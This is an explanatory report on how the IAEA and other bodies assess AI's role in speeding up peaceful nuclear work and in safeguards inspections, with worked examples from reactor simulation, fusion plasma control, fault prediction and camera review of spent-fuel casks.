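# How International Bodies Assess AI's Effect on Nuclear Technology and Safeguards

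## The International Atomic Energy Agency, its safeguards and the question about AI

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is an intergovernmental organisation in Vienna that promotes the peaceful use of nuclear technology and checks that states do not use it to make weapons. Its founding treaty, the Statute, came into force in July 1957. The IAEA's staff write international safety standards, inspect nuclear sites around the world, and help countries use reactors and radiation for electricity, medicine and farming. Governments and researchers now want to know whether artificial intelligence (AI) will speed up nuclear technology and, if so, whether this will help peaceful users, inspectors or people who want a bomb.

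Every member state has one vote in the IAEA's General Conference, which meets once a year. A Board of Governors of 35 states makes most of the decisions that matter for inspections. The General Conference elects 22 of them, and the outgoing Board picks the other 13 from the countries most advanced in nuclear technology, worldwide and by region. The Board appoints a Director General, who works under its authority, for four years with the General Conference's approval. Rafael Grossi, an Argentine diplomat, has held the post since December 2019. He is also a candidate for UN Secretary-General, as Guillermo Idiart (2026) reported in *Rafael Grossi*, an interview for the newspaper La Nación. The Security Council had still not agreed on anyone in early December, according to ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026).

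### Two duties in one Statute

Under Article II of the IAEA Statute, the agency must try to "accelerate and enlarge" atomic energy's contribution to peace, health and prosperity. It must also ensure, "so far as it is able", that its assistance does not further any military purpose. People in the field call these two duties the dual mandate.

The promotional duty covers atomic energy anywhere in the world, but the protective duty, read literally, covers only help that the IAEA itself provides, requests, supervises or controls. If a state built a weapon entirely on its own, the IAEA would not have failed in any duty under Article II.

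Article III lists what the IAEA may do to carry out these duties. Much of the list covers promotional work, including assisting research, arranging supplies of material, spreading scientific information and training scientists. Safety standards and safeguards each have their own paragraph. Safeguards are the inspections, measurements, records and analysis the IAEA uses to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. The IAEA may apply them to its own assistance and, "at the request of the parties", to any agreement between states. Neither article gives priority to promotion or protection, and whether the two conflict is disputed.

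The provision about agreements between states became the important one with the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968. The treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States). All other parties promise never to make or acquire nuclear weapons, and they accept IAEA safeguards on all nuclear material in their peaceful activities. In return they keep what Article IV calls an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, and all parties undertake to exchange equipment and knowledge as fully as possible. Like the Statute, the NPT therefore provides for both spreading nuclear technology and policing it.

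### How safeguards work

The IAEA applies safeguards under agreements with individual states, and by its count 191 states had one in force in June 2025. Nearly all are comprehensive agreements, which cover all the nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the exceptions are India, Israel and Pakistan, which accept safeguards only on particular items and facilities, and the five nuclear-weapon states, which volunteer some of their civilian sites.

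Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, a state must run a national accounting system, divide its nuclear sites into areas, measure the nuclear material that enters and leaves each area, and report the figures to the IAEA. It must also describe the design of every nuclear facility. Since 1992 the IAEA has asked for this description as soon as a government decides to build. Previously, a state could wait until 180 days before nuclear material was due to arrive.

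Inspectors then compare the declaration with the plant. They go through the operator's books, count fuel assemblies, weigh and measure material, and send samples to laboratories. They leave seals and cameras so that nobody can move material unnoticed between visits. They do not measure everything, so a plan for fresh fuel might call for a 50 per cent chance of catching a gross defect.

The arithmetic is bookkeeping. For each area and period, the material unaccounted for (MUF) is:

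MUF = (opening stock + additions − removals) − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 1,000 kg of nuclear material, receives 200 kg and ships 150 kg. It should then hold 1,050 kg. If the measured closing stock is 1,048 kg, the 2 kg difference is called material unaccounted for (MUF). This does not necessarily mean that anyone took it. Where material flows through a plant as powder or liquid, every measurement carries some error, and the IAEA has to state the limits of accuracy along with the figure. But that error can also hide diversion, which is the removal of declared material from peaceful use. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) lists diversion under cover of MUF among the known methods of concealment.

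In 2025, IAEA inspectors made nearly 3,000 verifications in the field, in 191 states, and collected nearly 1,000 samples. They kept nearly 1,400 cameras running and checked more than 24,000 seals, and the IAEA acquired more than 2,800 commercial satellite images. The IAEA gave these figures in a video at its safeguards symposium in November 2026, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

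Analysts in Vienna look for anything a state has left out of its declarations. For each country, a State Evaluation Group compares the declarations and inspection results with satellite images, trade records, scientific papers, news reports and information from other governments. It also carries out an "acquisition path analysis", which identifies the technically plausible routes by which the country could obtain enough material for a weapon, so that inspectors can direct their effort accordingly. One route might begin with declared spent fuel and continue with secret processing. The analysts do not judge whether the government wants a weapon, but they do consider the country's technical capabilities, which are one of six "State-specific factors" that the IAEA uses in planning. If AI gave a country's engineers new abilities, the change should appear in the assessment of those capabilities.

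Each year, after internal committees review the evidence, the IAEA draws a safeguards conclusion for each state, and the Director General reports the results to the Board. The IAEA acknowledges that absolute assurance is impossible and offers "credible assurances" instead. Even its most favourable finding, that all nuclear material in a country remained in peaceful activities, means that the IAEA evaluated all the information available to it and found no indication to the contrary. If the Board finds that the IAEA cannot verify that a state has not diverted nuclear material, it can refer the matter to the Security Council.

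All of this depends on access. Grossi told the General Conference in September 2026 that the IAEA had withdrawn its inspectors from Iran, according to Anadolu Agency's *UAEA Başkanı Grossi, küresel nükleer silahlanmaya karşı uyarıda bulundu*. He said the agency had made only one field inspection there in more than six months, at the Bushehr power plant in June. In Ukraine, a milder case, the IAEA could not give the country its most favourable finding for 2025 because the war kept inspectors from verifying some previously declared material. A European Union statement published by the EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service, also noted that inspectors had found no sign of proliferation there.

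### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

The IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States*, commonly called INFCIRC/153, is the template for comprehensive safeguards agreements. The Board approved it in April 1971. A state that signs on these terms accepts safeguards on "all source or special fissionable material in all peaceful nuclear activities" on its territory or under its control. The stated aim is the "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material", and to deter diversion through the risk of early detection.

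The drafters also worried about burdening industry. The IAEA must avoid hampering a state's economic and technological development, ask for no more information than it needs, and concentrate on the stages of the fuel cycle closest to weapons material. These stages are uranium enrichment, which raises the share of the isotope uranium-235, and reprocessing, which separates plutonium from spent fuel. Although INFCIRC/153 formally covered all of a state's material from the start, inspectors spent their time on what states had declared.

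The gap in safeguards became clear in Iraq, which belonged to the NPT and had a comprehensive safeguards agreement. Inspectors had checked the material Iraq declared and found no fault with it, but they had done little to check whether the declaration was complete. After the 1991 Gulf War, IAEA teams working under a Security Council mandate uncovered a large secret uranium enrichment programme. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, a research centre that safeguards inspectors visited regularly.

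The IAEA responded in stages. In 1992 it demanded that states provide design information earlier. In 1993 it began Programme 93+2, a review that sorted possible reforms into those it could adopt under its existing legal authority and those that needed new consent from states. The second group became the Model Additional Protocol, which the Board approved in May 1997.

A state with an Additional Protocol tells the IAEA about much that the older agreements left out, such as its uranium mines, its fuel-cycle research, and its manufacture and export of specialised equipment. It also lets inspectors into more places, at shorter notice. States can decline to sign, and many have. Of the 182 states with comprehensive agreements in force during 2024, 137 also had an Additional Protocol, and the IAEA concluded for 75 of those that all their nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. The IAEA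 calls this the "broader conclusion" and draws it only for states with both instruments. It did not draw it for the other 107 states with comprehensive agreements. The IAEA is not accusing those states of anything, but the figure shows how much of the search for undeclared activity, meaning nuclear work that a state was obliged to report and did not, was unfinished before AI was involved.

INFCIRC/153 also contains a clause on technology that advocates of AI in inspections can cite. Paragraph 6 requires the IAEA to "take full account of technological developments in the field of safeguards" and to use instruments at strategic points as far as "present or future technology permits". The clause is binding wherever a state has signed an agreement on this model. For instance, it appears as Article 6 of Iran's agreement, the IAEA's *INFCIRC/214*.

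The qualifier "in the field of safeguards" limits paragraph 6 to the inspectors' own tools, so it does not require the IAEA to study what a new technology might do for a state that wants to cheat. The older safeguards system of 1965, reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026), was looser. It required the IAEA to review its principles and procedures periodically in the light of experience and of "technological developments" in general. The Additional Protocol has a more practical provision that lets the Board amend the protocol's lists of reportable activities and equipment on the advice of experts.

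### What counts as a significant quantity

Since the aim is to detect the diversion of "significant quantities", the IAEA needs a number for each material. It defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". The values in the *Safeguards Glossary* are these:

| Material | Significant quantity |
|---|---|
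| Plutonium (with less than 80% plutonium-238) | 8 kg |
| Uranium-233 | 8 kg |
| High enriched uranium (20% uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 |
| Uranium below 20% uranium-235 | 75 kg of uranium-235, or 10 tonnes of natural or 20 tonnes of depleted uranium |
| Thorium | 20 tonnes |

These figures are for planning inspections. They allow for losses in processing, and the IAEA warns against confusing them with critical masses. In *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, the nonproliferation analyst George Moore (2025) objects to the common practice of treating them as the minimum needed for a bomb. He notes that the US Department of Energy makes different assumptions about the adversary and uses half the IAEA's figure for plutonium. If the IAEA did the same, its inspectors would have to visit about twice as often, and member states would have to pay for it. The figures are therefore partly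 a compromise over cost, and Moore thinks there is an arguable "hole" in the system if a state could divert enough for a weapon while staying below them.

The IAEA assigns each form of nuclear material a conversion time, an estimate of how long a state would need to turn it into weapon components. The estimates range from about a week to a year. The IAEA assumes that the state has already built every facility it needs, tested its processes and finished the non-nuclear parts. An AI system that supplied missing know-how would therefore do little to shorten these estimates, because the IAEA already assumes the state has that know-how. If AI affects proliferation, the effect is more likely to come earlier, in whether a state can obtain the material and whether anyone notices.

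### Three questions about AI

Discussions of "AI's effect" on nuclear technology usually combine three questions. The first is whether AI aids peaceful work by helping engineers design, license or operate reactors faster or more cheaply. The second is whether it improves verification by helping inspectors and analysts detect more, or detect it sooner. The third is whether it makes proliferation easier by reducing the time, money or skill a state or group would need to get a weapon.

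In the announcement of a webinar called *Artificial Intelligence, Proliferation Resistance, and Security by Design*, the US National Academies present AI as a possible tool for analysing proliferation risks, monitoring materials and comparing reactor designs before construction. It is reasonable to discuss these uses together, since making a plant easier to inspect is partly a design problem, but evidence about one does not carry over to the others. A reactor company can time its design work with and without AI. The IAEA can test software on camera footage that its inspectors have already reviewed. Nobody can run an open trial of whether AI helps a government build a bomb, so claims about proliferation must rely on indirect evidence.

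How AI changes nuclear technology also affects safeguards. If AI leads to more reactors sooner, inspectors will have more sites and more nuclear material to cover. Software that helps one team improve a civilian process may also help another team develop weapons.

The IAEA's legal basis for work on AI is also uneven. The first aim in Article II of its Statute is to "accelerate" the peaceful use of atomic energy, and paragraph 6 of INFCIRC/153 provides a basis for improving inspections. The IAEA has no comparable instruction to examine AI's effect on proliferation. It has only its general task of detecting diversion and undeclared activity, and its analysts' practice of considering what each state is technically able to do. That is probably enough authority to study the problem, but the IAEA's officials and member states must still decide that they want it studied.

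The use of AI in the command of existing nuclear weapons is a different question. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) calls for new safety reviews of this use in every country that has nuclear weapons.

### Who assesses the matter

Five international bodies or processes deal with some part of these questions, and only the IAEA among them has inspectors.

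- The IAEA promotes peaceful nuclear technology, sets safety standards and verifies that states keep nuclear material in peaceful use.
- The Nuclear Energy Agency of the OECD, a Paris-based club of mostly industrialised countries, helps its members with the science, economics and law of safe nuclear power.
- The NPT review conferences bring the treaty's parties together, normally every five years, to judge how well it is working and to seek agreement on next steps.
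- The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly set up in 2025, summarises the evidence on AI's opportunities, risks and effects outside the military domain.
- The International AI Safety Report, by independent experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reviews research on the abilities and risks of general-purpose AI, meaning systems such as large language models that can do many kinds of task.

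## The case for using AI to speed up peaceful nuclear science and power

The IAEA began by promoting AI. In October 2021 it held a five-day online technical meeting for nuclear scientists, data scientists, engineers, medical experts and some ethics specialists. In its announcement, the IAEA said it was "backing AI and its enormous potential" to speed up the peaceful uses of nuclear technology. It wanted the participants to produce a roadmap for working together.

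The IAEA published the roadmap the next year as *Artificial Intelligence for Accelerating Nuclear Applications, Science and Technology* (2022). Brookhaven National Laboratory, in the United States, also circulates the text under the name of a staff member, Brown (2022). The roadmap covers ten fields: human health, food and agriculture, water and the environment, nuclear data, nuclear physics, fusion, nuclear power, radiation protection, nuclear security, and safeguards. Outside nuclear power, doctors already use AI to outline tumours before radiotherapy, and hydrologists use it to analyse isotopes in rain, which helps them trace how water moves.

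The contributors to the 2022 publication use the word "accelerating" from its title in several senses: a computer program finishes sooner, scientists make discoveries sooner, or whole fields move "toward the IAEA goals of contributing to peace, health, and prosperity", which is the language of Article II. Researchers can time only the first of these. Much of the publication concerns what AI could do, so readers have to check which gains anyone has measured.

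### Priorities and worries in 2022

Most of the contributors' requests to the IAEA concern data. Reactor operators treat their records as sensitive. Fusion laboratories keep theirs behind firewalls and in different formats, and some researchers fear that a rival will publish first. The contributors therefore ask the IAEA to host shared databases, build libraries of artificial plant data, set standard tests for comparing algorithms and train nuclear scientists in AI. They also propose more coordinated research projects, in which 10 to 15 institutes typically work together for three to five years. For nuclear power, they want a roadmap to guide regulators.

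The physics chapter describes national trade and export rules as one of the key limits on international collaboration, and suggests that the IAEA sponsor work to standardise AI research that falls outside those rules. This seems a reasonable request, since it leaves the controls alone, but it shows that the contributors were thinking about how to spread knowledge.

In the ethics chapter, Ruttkamp-Bloem, Taebi and Barbarino propose a new discipline, the Ethics of Nuclear and AI Technologies. They ask who is responsible when an AI system in a nuclear setting causes harm, how people can keep meaningful control of systems they cannot fully explain, and whether poorer countries will have a say in the rules. They allow that there may be situations in which nobody should combine the two technologies. Their history of nuclear ethics describes proliferation as dominating the early debates, but they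 do not list it among the new themes for the combined field.

The IAEA is more confident in its popular summary, *Seven Ways AI Will Change Nuclear Science and Technology*, which does not mention the missing data or the licensing problems.

### Faster reactor simulations

Reactor engineers need to know how neutrons, heat and coolant affect one another. For example, warmer water is less dense and slows neutrons less, which changes the reactor's power and, in turn, the water's temperature. Computing these interactions in full takes hours to days, according to *CTF4Nuclear* (2026), which is too slow to follow a reactor as it runs.

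A surrogate model is a cheap imitation of the slow program. Engineers run the full simulator many times with different inputs, record the results, and train a model (nowadays often a neural network) to reproduce them:

Ŝ(θ, x, u) ≈ S(θ, x, u)

Here S is the full simulator, Ŝ the surrogate, θ the physical properties of the reactor, x its starting state and u the operator's control actions. The surrogate saves computing time overall only if it is used enough to make up for the time spent training it. Suppose a full run takes five hours and training requires 1,000 of them, or 5,000 hours of computing. If the surrogate is then 1,000 times faster, each of its runs takes 18 seconds, and it begins to save time overall after about 1,000 runs.

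Beja-Battais, Grossetête and Vayatis (2025) achieved speed-ups of that size in *Enhancing Nuclear Reactor Core Simulation through Data-Based Surrogate Models*, cutting computing time by a factor of up to 1,000. Their work supports a system that the French reactor company Framatome developed to help operators vary a plant's output as wind and solar power rise and fall. The system uses model predictive control, in which a computer simulates the effects of many possible control moves, picks the best, and starts again when new readings arrive. A slow simulator makes this impractical. The researchers built one surrogate from data alone and another from data and physical equations.

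The measured thousandfold gain is in computing time, and "up to" marks it as the best case. It was also measured against a set of ordinary differential equations, which describe the core far more simply than the simulations that run for days. Gains elsewhere are smaller. The 2022 publication cites a tenfold speedup from using surrogates inside simulation code for inertial fusion, in which lasers or particle beams compress a fuel pellet. Researchers are also trying the method on new designs. *Neural Operator-Based Surrogate Model for CFD* (2026) applies it to the coiled steam generator of a small modular reactor (SMR), a reactor that companies mean to build in standard units.

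*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that surrogates in general inherit the limitations of the simulators they copy and add errors of their own, so scientists should use them for broad searches and then confirm the results with the original simulator, which takes more computation. Reactor engineers already have reason to work this way. Fuel can be arranged in a core in an enormous number of patterns, and AI can find a promising one quickly, but the final evaluation still uses computer codes that the regulator has licensed.

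Surrogate models are harder to compare than they should be. According to *CTF4Nuclear*, existing benchmark exercises, including those of the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency, lack a shared set of test cases withheld from developers. Without one, a team can more easily tune its model to the test, even by accident.

### Controlling fusion plasma

Speed matters more directly in fusion. A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that uses magnets to hold a plasma, a gas of charged particles hotter than the Sun's core. Sometimes the plasma loses its heat and confinement within milliseconds, which physicists call a disruption. Tokamak power plants will have to avoid disruptions.

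An AI predictor reads the machine's instruments, estimates whether a disruption is coming, and triggers a countermeasure if so. *A real-time disruption prediction and mitigation system for the EXL-50U spherical torus* (2026) describes an example from J-TEXT, a Chinese tokamak. A plasma that is too dense can disrupt, so the J-TEXT team connected a neural network to the system that controls density. When the network predicts a disruption, the control system immediately closes the valve that feeds in gas. The average warning time was about 40 milliseconds, much less than a person needs to react. The EXL-50U team has built a similar chain from measurement to countermeasure for its own machine.

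The J-TEXT figure comes from a working device, which makes it better evidence than most in this field. But it is an average, so some warnings must have been shorter. A predictor's usefulness also depends on how many disruptions it misses and how often it interrupts a healthy plasma. According to the EXL-50U researchers, an earlier system that used a simpler kind of machine learning ran online during a long experimental campaign and kept a high success rate with few false alarms.

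AI can also steer the plasma. The 2022 publication cites work by Degrave and colleagues, who used reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, to control a tokamak's magnets. *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* (2025) describes a control system and experiments on an American tokamak. In laser fusion, Gopalaswamy and colleagues reported in 2019 that statistical modelling had helped them triple the energy yield of their experiments. This was a measured physical improvement, whereas most of the field's claims concern computing.

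The fusion chapter of the 2022 publication warns that black-box models cannot extrapolate to conditions for which no data exist. A future power plant would have to run under such conditions, and its operators could hardly collect hundreds of disruptions to train a predictor. Given these results, the publication's claim that AI could significantly accelerate fusion research is plausible, but it remains an expectation, and the publication gives no date for a power plant.

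### Predicting faults in working plants

Fault prediction starts from a model of normal behaviour. The model learns how a plant's sensor readings usually move together, then calculates what each reading should be at a given moment. The difference between the two is the residual:

r = measured value − expected value

The software raises an alert when the gap between a sensor reading and the model's prediction exceeds a set limit. For example, a pump bearing might have a fixed alarm at 80°C. If the model predicts 61°C at the current power level and the sensor reads 67°C, something may be wearing out even though the alarm hasn't tripped. Because readings also shift whenever operators change the reactor's power, the software has to tell a normal change from a fault. *Artificial Intelligence in Reactor Physics* (2025) describes a system with separate modules for recognising power changes, detecting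 faults and diagnosing them, which worked effectively in tests under different power changes.

The best figure in the 2022 publication is for the drives that move control rods in pressurised water reactors, where machine learning found anomalies with about 96 per cent accuracy in nearly real time. Metallic deposits can keep a drive's grippers from closing fully, so that it drops a rod and the plant may lose a lot of operating time. The electric currents in the drive's coils show early signs of this, but experts can spend hundreds of hours checking thousands of measurements to find them.

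The labour saving looks real, but when faults are rare, most of the alerts from a model with 96 per cent accuracy can still be false. Suppose 100 of 10,000 measurements show a fault, and the model judges both good and bad measurements correctly 96 per cent of the time. It will catch 96 faults but also flag 396 healthy measurements, so four in five alerts will be false. An expert can still check 492 measurements much faster than 10,000, which may be reason enough to use the tool. The contributors wanted more examples before anyone deployed it.

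Outsiders often cannot check such results. For example, *Enhancing failure prediction in nuclear industry* (Mahamadou Saley, Moyaux and colleagues, 2025) combines engineers' knowledge with confidential plant data. The confidentiality is manageable for a plant owner, who has the records, but it leaves governments with less evidence of how well these methods work across the industry.

### Steps that take as long as before

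None of these tools builds a reactor. If a task takes up a share f of a project's time, and AI makes that task k times faster, the whole project takes

new time = old time × (1 − f + f/k)

If everyone on a ten-year project waits a total of six months for simulations, a surrogate model that is 1,000 times faster would save almost all of that time. One that is a million times faster would save a few hours more.

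Physical work takes up much of the remaining time. To qualify a new fuel, developers have to irradiate samples in a reactor and then examine them. Better models may reduce the number of experiments, as the 2022 contributors expect, but they do not make the samples age faster. Builders still have to pour concrete, forge and weld heavy parts, and test what they have installed. AI scheduling may prevent some delays in construction, but the sources above include no measurements of the time saved on a finished plant.

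Software can help a licence applicant search old decisions and prepare documents, but the regulator must still judge the evidence, and a design that relies on AI adds to what it must judge. In 2022 the contributors saw no clear route to a licence for AI applications that affect safety or security, and warned that this could keep such applications out of working plants.

### The 2025 guidance for the power industry

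The IAEA's *Considerations for Deploying Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Nuclear Power Industry* (NR-T-1.26), published in September 2025, is more sober. An international working committee on innovation in operating plants prepared it. It gives experts' opinions, not a consensus of member states. The IAEA left the safety and security of AI to a separate publication.

The experts see value in AI across a plant's life, from design to decommissioning. They also report that most proposed applications are still in pilot phases and that adoption is slow. They advise plant owners to ask why they need AI at all and whether some other technology would do the job. Their examples give a fair idea of the evidence:

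| Use of AI | Reported benefit | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Arranging fuel in the core with a genetic algorithm | Fuel cycles 118 and 179 days longer | Result of an optimisation study |
| Arranging fuel rods with reinforcement learning | Rods could last about 5% longer | Expected |
| Checking reactor parts with ultrasound | Faster, more reliable inspections | Some tools in field trials |
| Predicting moisture in a boiling water reactor's steam | Better planning of fuel reloads; no figure | In use |
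| Sorting reports of plant problems | Fewer hours of evaluation; no figure | In use at several plants |
| Planning maintenance shutdowns from past schedules | Fewer scheduling errors; no figure | In use at one utility |

The numbers in these examples all come from studies or expectations, not from tools in daily use. Utilities may well have measured the benefits of those tools without publishing the results.

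A genetic algorithm starts with many possible arrangements of fuel, keeps the best, combines and alters them, and repeats the process. In this study the improved arrangements contained more fissile material, so some of the extra days in the longer fuel cycles presumably came from extra fuel. A longer cycle means fewer shutdowns for refuelling, which is an economic gain for an existing plant.

The moisture model is a more convincing but modest example. Water droplets in the steam can damage a turbine and expose workers to more radiation. Operators use the model's predictions to plan fuel reloads and schedule operations. Its developers built physical constraints into it because nuclear datasets tend to be small.

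According to the experts, a local improvement can fail to produce an overall financial gain. The tool may fit badly into existing procedures, or staff may have to supervise it so closely that they save no time. New reactor designs also have no operating history for a model to learn from, so developers have to rely on simulated data or records from older plants.

The guidance describes large language models mainly as tools for working with text. Plants have tried using them to summarise training material, write exams, and search maintenance records that staff could previously search only by keyword. These uses are helpful because a plant has a great many documents, and an error in a summary is easier to catch than one in a control system. The published speed-ups in simulation and plasma control come instead from models that researchers built for one task. If general-purpose AI takes over more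 of the engineering, evidence from 2022 or even 2025 will be a poor guide to how much time it saves.

### Research centres, customers and a search company

The IAEA has chosen two American universities to continue this work. It made MIT's Plasma Science and Fusion Center its first collaborating centre for accelerating fusion research, with an emphasis on AI. It then made Purdue University's Center for Science of Information its first collaborating centre for AI in nuclear power. According to the IAEA, the Purdue agreement runs for five years and covers reactor design, plant operations and training.

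The Purdue centre is also to help set up a "benchmarking hub", where researchers would compare AI tools on common problems. Hany Abdel-Khalik, a professor there, argued that without reliable numbers the nuclear community would be less able to use AI's potential. He is right, and it is a frank admission at the start of a promotional programme. Abdel-Khalik also co-wrote the nuclear power chapter in 2022, and C. Rea of MIT co-wrote the fusion chapter, so some of the people who recommended this work now have colleagues who carry it out.

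In December 2025 the IAEA held its first symposium on AI and nuclear energy, in Vienna. According to the IAEA's *International Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Energy*, the organisers wanted to explore the "mutual benefit" of using AI to improve the nuclear industry and nuclear plants to power AI's data centres. Nuclear Engineering International's *IAEA hosts first AI nuclear symposium* reported 252 registered organisations, among them 23 nuclear operators, 25 suppliers, 13 AI and technology companies, 29 regulators and eight non-governmental organisations.

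Grossi called the relationship between AI and nuclear technology "Atoms for Algorithms". He said AI already helped with maintenance, reactor modelling, accident simulation and inspectors' review of surveillance footage, but that a human still needed to check its output. He gave many reasons for optimism, but the report of his speech includes no measured savings from any of these four uses.

Much of his argument was about demand from technology companies, which have money and need steady power for their data centres. That demand could lead to more reactors even if AI never improved reactor design, so this claim is separate from the one about faster engineering. It also depends on forecasts, which have a mixed record. When the IAEA announced the symposium, it cited an estimate from the separate International Energy Agency (IEA) that data centres had used about 460 terawatt-hours of electricity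 in 2022 and could pass 1,000 by 2026. Enlit World's *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (April 2026) put the figure for 2025 at about 485. In October 2026, Grossi told the UN General Assembly that nuclear power use could more than triple by 2060, partly because of AI, according to nuclear-news' *Rafael Grossi enthusiastic about the future of the nuclear energy industry* (2026).

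During the symposium, Grossi also signed an agreement with Trey Lauderdale, the founder of Atomic Canyon, a Californian company that makes AI search tools for the nuclear industry. The company may use the IAEA's unclassified information, including its publications, to refine its models, and the two sides will develop tools to search that information. Atomic Canyon trained its earlier Neutron software on millions of pages from the US nuclear regulator, Nuclear Engineering International reported. The same report said the company's newer product is supposed to find critical information in "seconds rather than hours", but cited no test. The claim is plausible for a single search, though it would be more useful to know how much sooner an applicant gets a licence.

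The same magazine reported that the agreement would speed up the deployment of advanced American reactors for national security, in line with an executive order by President Trump. This American aim is an odd one for an agency that must keep its assistance from serving military purposes. But the agreement seems harmless enough on this point, since it covers unclassified material and anyone can already download the IAEA's publications.

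The IAEA also has a practical interest in such tools. *Improving the Quality of Scientific Repositories Using AI* (Bales, 2026) reports that the agency's library of nuclear literature passed 5 million items in 2025, and gives budget pressure as one reason for automating work on it. *IAEA Unveils 2024 Annual Report* (Midgley, 2025) notes that the agency is also developing AI to analyse reactor designs and has issued guidelines on generative AI.

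### Programmes in 2026

The work that began in 2026 is mostly preparation. In March, the IAEA launched a project on how radiation changes polymers, which matters for healthcare and industry. The project aims to build a database over the next five years and, in the long term, to develop machine learning models that predict the changes, according to Nuclear News' *IAEA project aims to develop polymer irradiation model* (2026). The IAEA has also started a research project on protecting AI in nuclear facilities from manipulation and misuse, according to Digital Watch's *IAEA launches initiative to protect AI in nuclear facilities*.

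In May the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency and a Korean research institute brought more than 170 people to Jeju. The organisers wrote in the programme that they wanted to move from "isolated pilot use cases to system-wide transformation" (OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, 2026). Afterwards, *Harnessing AI to accelerate deployment and reduce costs for nuclear energy* (OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, 2026) reported that AI was "already delivering tangible value", but gave no figures. Participants thought the algorithms were no longer the main difficulty, and wanted better data, models that people can understand, and evidence good enough for regulators. The IAEA's contributors had asked for much the same in 2022.

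The IAEA's working group on AI in nuclear plants now has 30 member states and more than 130 experts. The group advised the IAEA to share its results with member states and ask what they need, so the IAEA arranged a technical meeting in Vienna for 30 November to 4 December 2026. The meeting's information sheet, *Technical Meeting on Artificial Intelligence Use in Nuclear Operations*, lists the group's seven task forces, which cover subjects including cybersecurity and training. One is developing benchmarks for the AI tools that plants use. If operators agree to run the benchmarks and publish the results, member states can compare measured gains.

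## The case for AI in safeguards inspections, with people drawing the conclusions

The IAEA's Department of Safeguards, which employs the inspectors and the analysts in Vienna, mostly wants AI to speed up the review of pictures and documents. It set out its position in *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification* (STR-406), which summarises a January 2025 workshop with 30 outside experts. According to the summary, AI already helps staff review camera footage and pick out useful public information, but it "cannot replace IAEA analysts and inspectors nor recommend safeguards conclusions".

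The word "cannot" could mean that the software isn't good enough, or that the IAEA wouldn't let it make recommendations however good it became. The summary also mentions a need to keep human control of findings and conclusions, which suggests the second reading. The statement is not a formal rule, since the workshop was meant to inform the department's internal policies on AI. But two of the department's directors signed the introduction, so the statement is a fair guide to what the managers think.

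### Where the workload is growing

The 2025 figures that Xinhua reported cover field verifications, samples and seals, which mostly require somebody to visit a site, and cameras and satellites, which produce pictures that somebody in an office has to look at.

The number of IAEA field verifications has barely changed, with more than 3,000 in 2024, at over 1,300 facilities and other locations, and nearly 3,000 in 2025. But the agency now acquires many more satellite images. It acquired 556 in 2017 and 1,768 in 2023, according to *AI for Nuclear Safeguards Verification* (Parada, Martindale and colleagues, 2024), a report from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. By 2025 the number had passed 2,800, about five times the 2017 total.

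The department has to work within its existing resources, so it is counting on better technology and better random selection of what to inspect, rather than more travel, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). When it revised its inspection plans for 45 states, the expected number of yearly field verifications stayed the same or fell in almost all of them. Parada and colleagues expect new types of reactor to add a good deal more material, sites and information.

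### Surveillance video

At nuclear power plants, cameras record the ponds where spent fuel cools and the routes it leaves by. Operators move the fuel in heavy shielded containers called casks. An inspector later goes through the pictures to check that the movements match what the operator declared.

The inspectors' older software could detect a change of scene, a black picture or a gap in the recording. Most changes of scene are innocent, because people walk past and cranes move, so inspectors still had to search the footage themselves. *Using deep machine learning to conduct object-based identification and motion detection*, a contribution by developers to an earlier safeguards symposium, describes this work as time-consuming and prone to error.

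IAEA staff have since built a system to detect casks in camera footage, described in *Tracking Spent Fuel Movements with a Modular Deep Learning System* (Thomas, Pollack and colleagues, 2024). Cameras send images to dedicated servers, where a neural network marks the times at which a cask moves. The marks appear in the inspectors' review program, which synchronizes footage from several cameras so that a reviewer can follow an object from one area to the next (*Next Generation Surveillance Review (NGSR)*). The software also starts a report and fills in the events it has found. The inspector watches the marked footage and decides what happened.

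*Deep Learning Systems for Increased Safeguards Surveillance Review Productivity* (Thomas, Alessandrello and colleagues, 2021) reports an early trial in which a neural network found casks in 475 pictures with a "mean average precision" of 92.9 per cent. The network was trained on roughly 1,900 other pictures, according to *Deep Learning Techniques To Increase Productivity Of Safeguards Surveillance Review*, and smaller training sets worked nearly as well.

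The score of 92.9 per cent is the area under a curve that plots precision against recall, not the share of casks that the network found. Precision is the share of the software's finds that are casks, and recall is the share of the casks that it finds. Developers can lower the software's threshold for reporting a cask, which raises recall but usually lowers precision. The score is good, but precision falls when the object is rare, and casks are probably far rarer in ordinary footage than in the test pictures.

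Results from working plants are harder to find. In 2024 the IAEA team wrote that its system was "far superior" to motion detection, but gave no figure. By mid-2025 the agency had authorised the method at seven facilities in Canada and validated it for one in Japan. The IAEA reported a "substantial reduction" in inspectors' review time, also without giving a figure.

Euratom, the European Union's nuclear inspectorate, checks sites in the EU alongside the IAEA and uses a tool from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service. The tool can cut the number of events that need close manual review from 700 in six months to 11, a reduction of 98 per cent, according to the centre's *How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards?* (2026). The centre says the tool still finds everything that matters, but does not give a count of missed events. It also says only that the tool "can"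 achieve this reduction, so 98 per cent may be a good result rather than a typical one.

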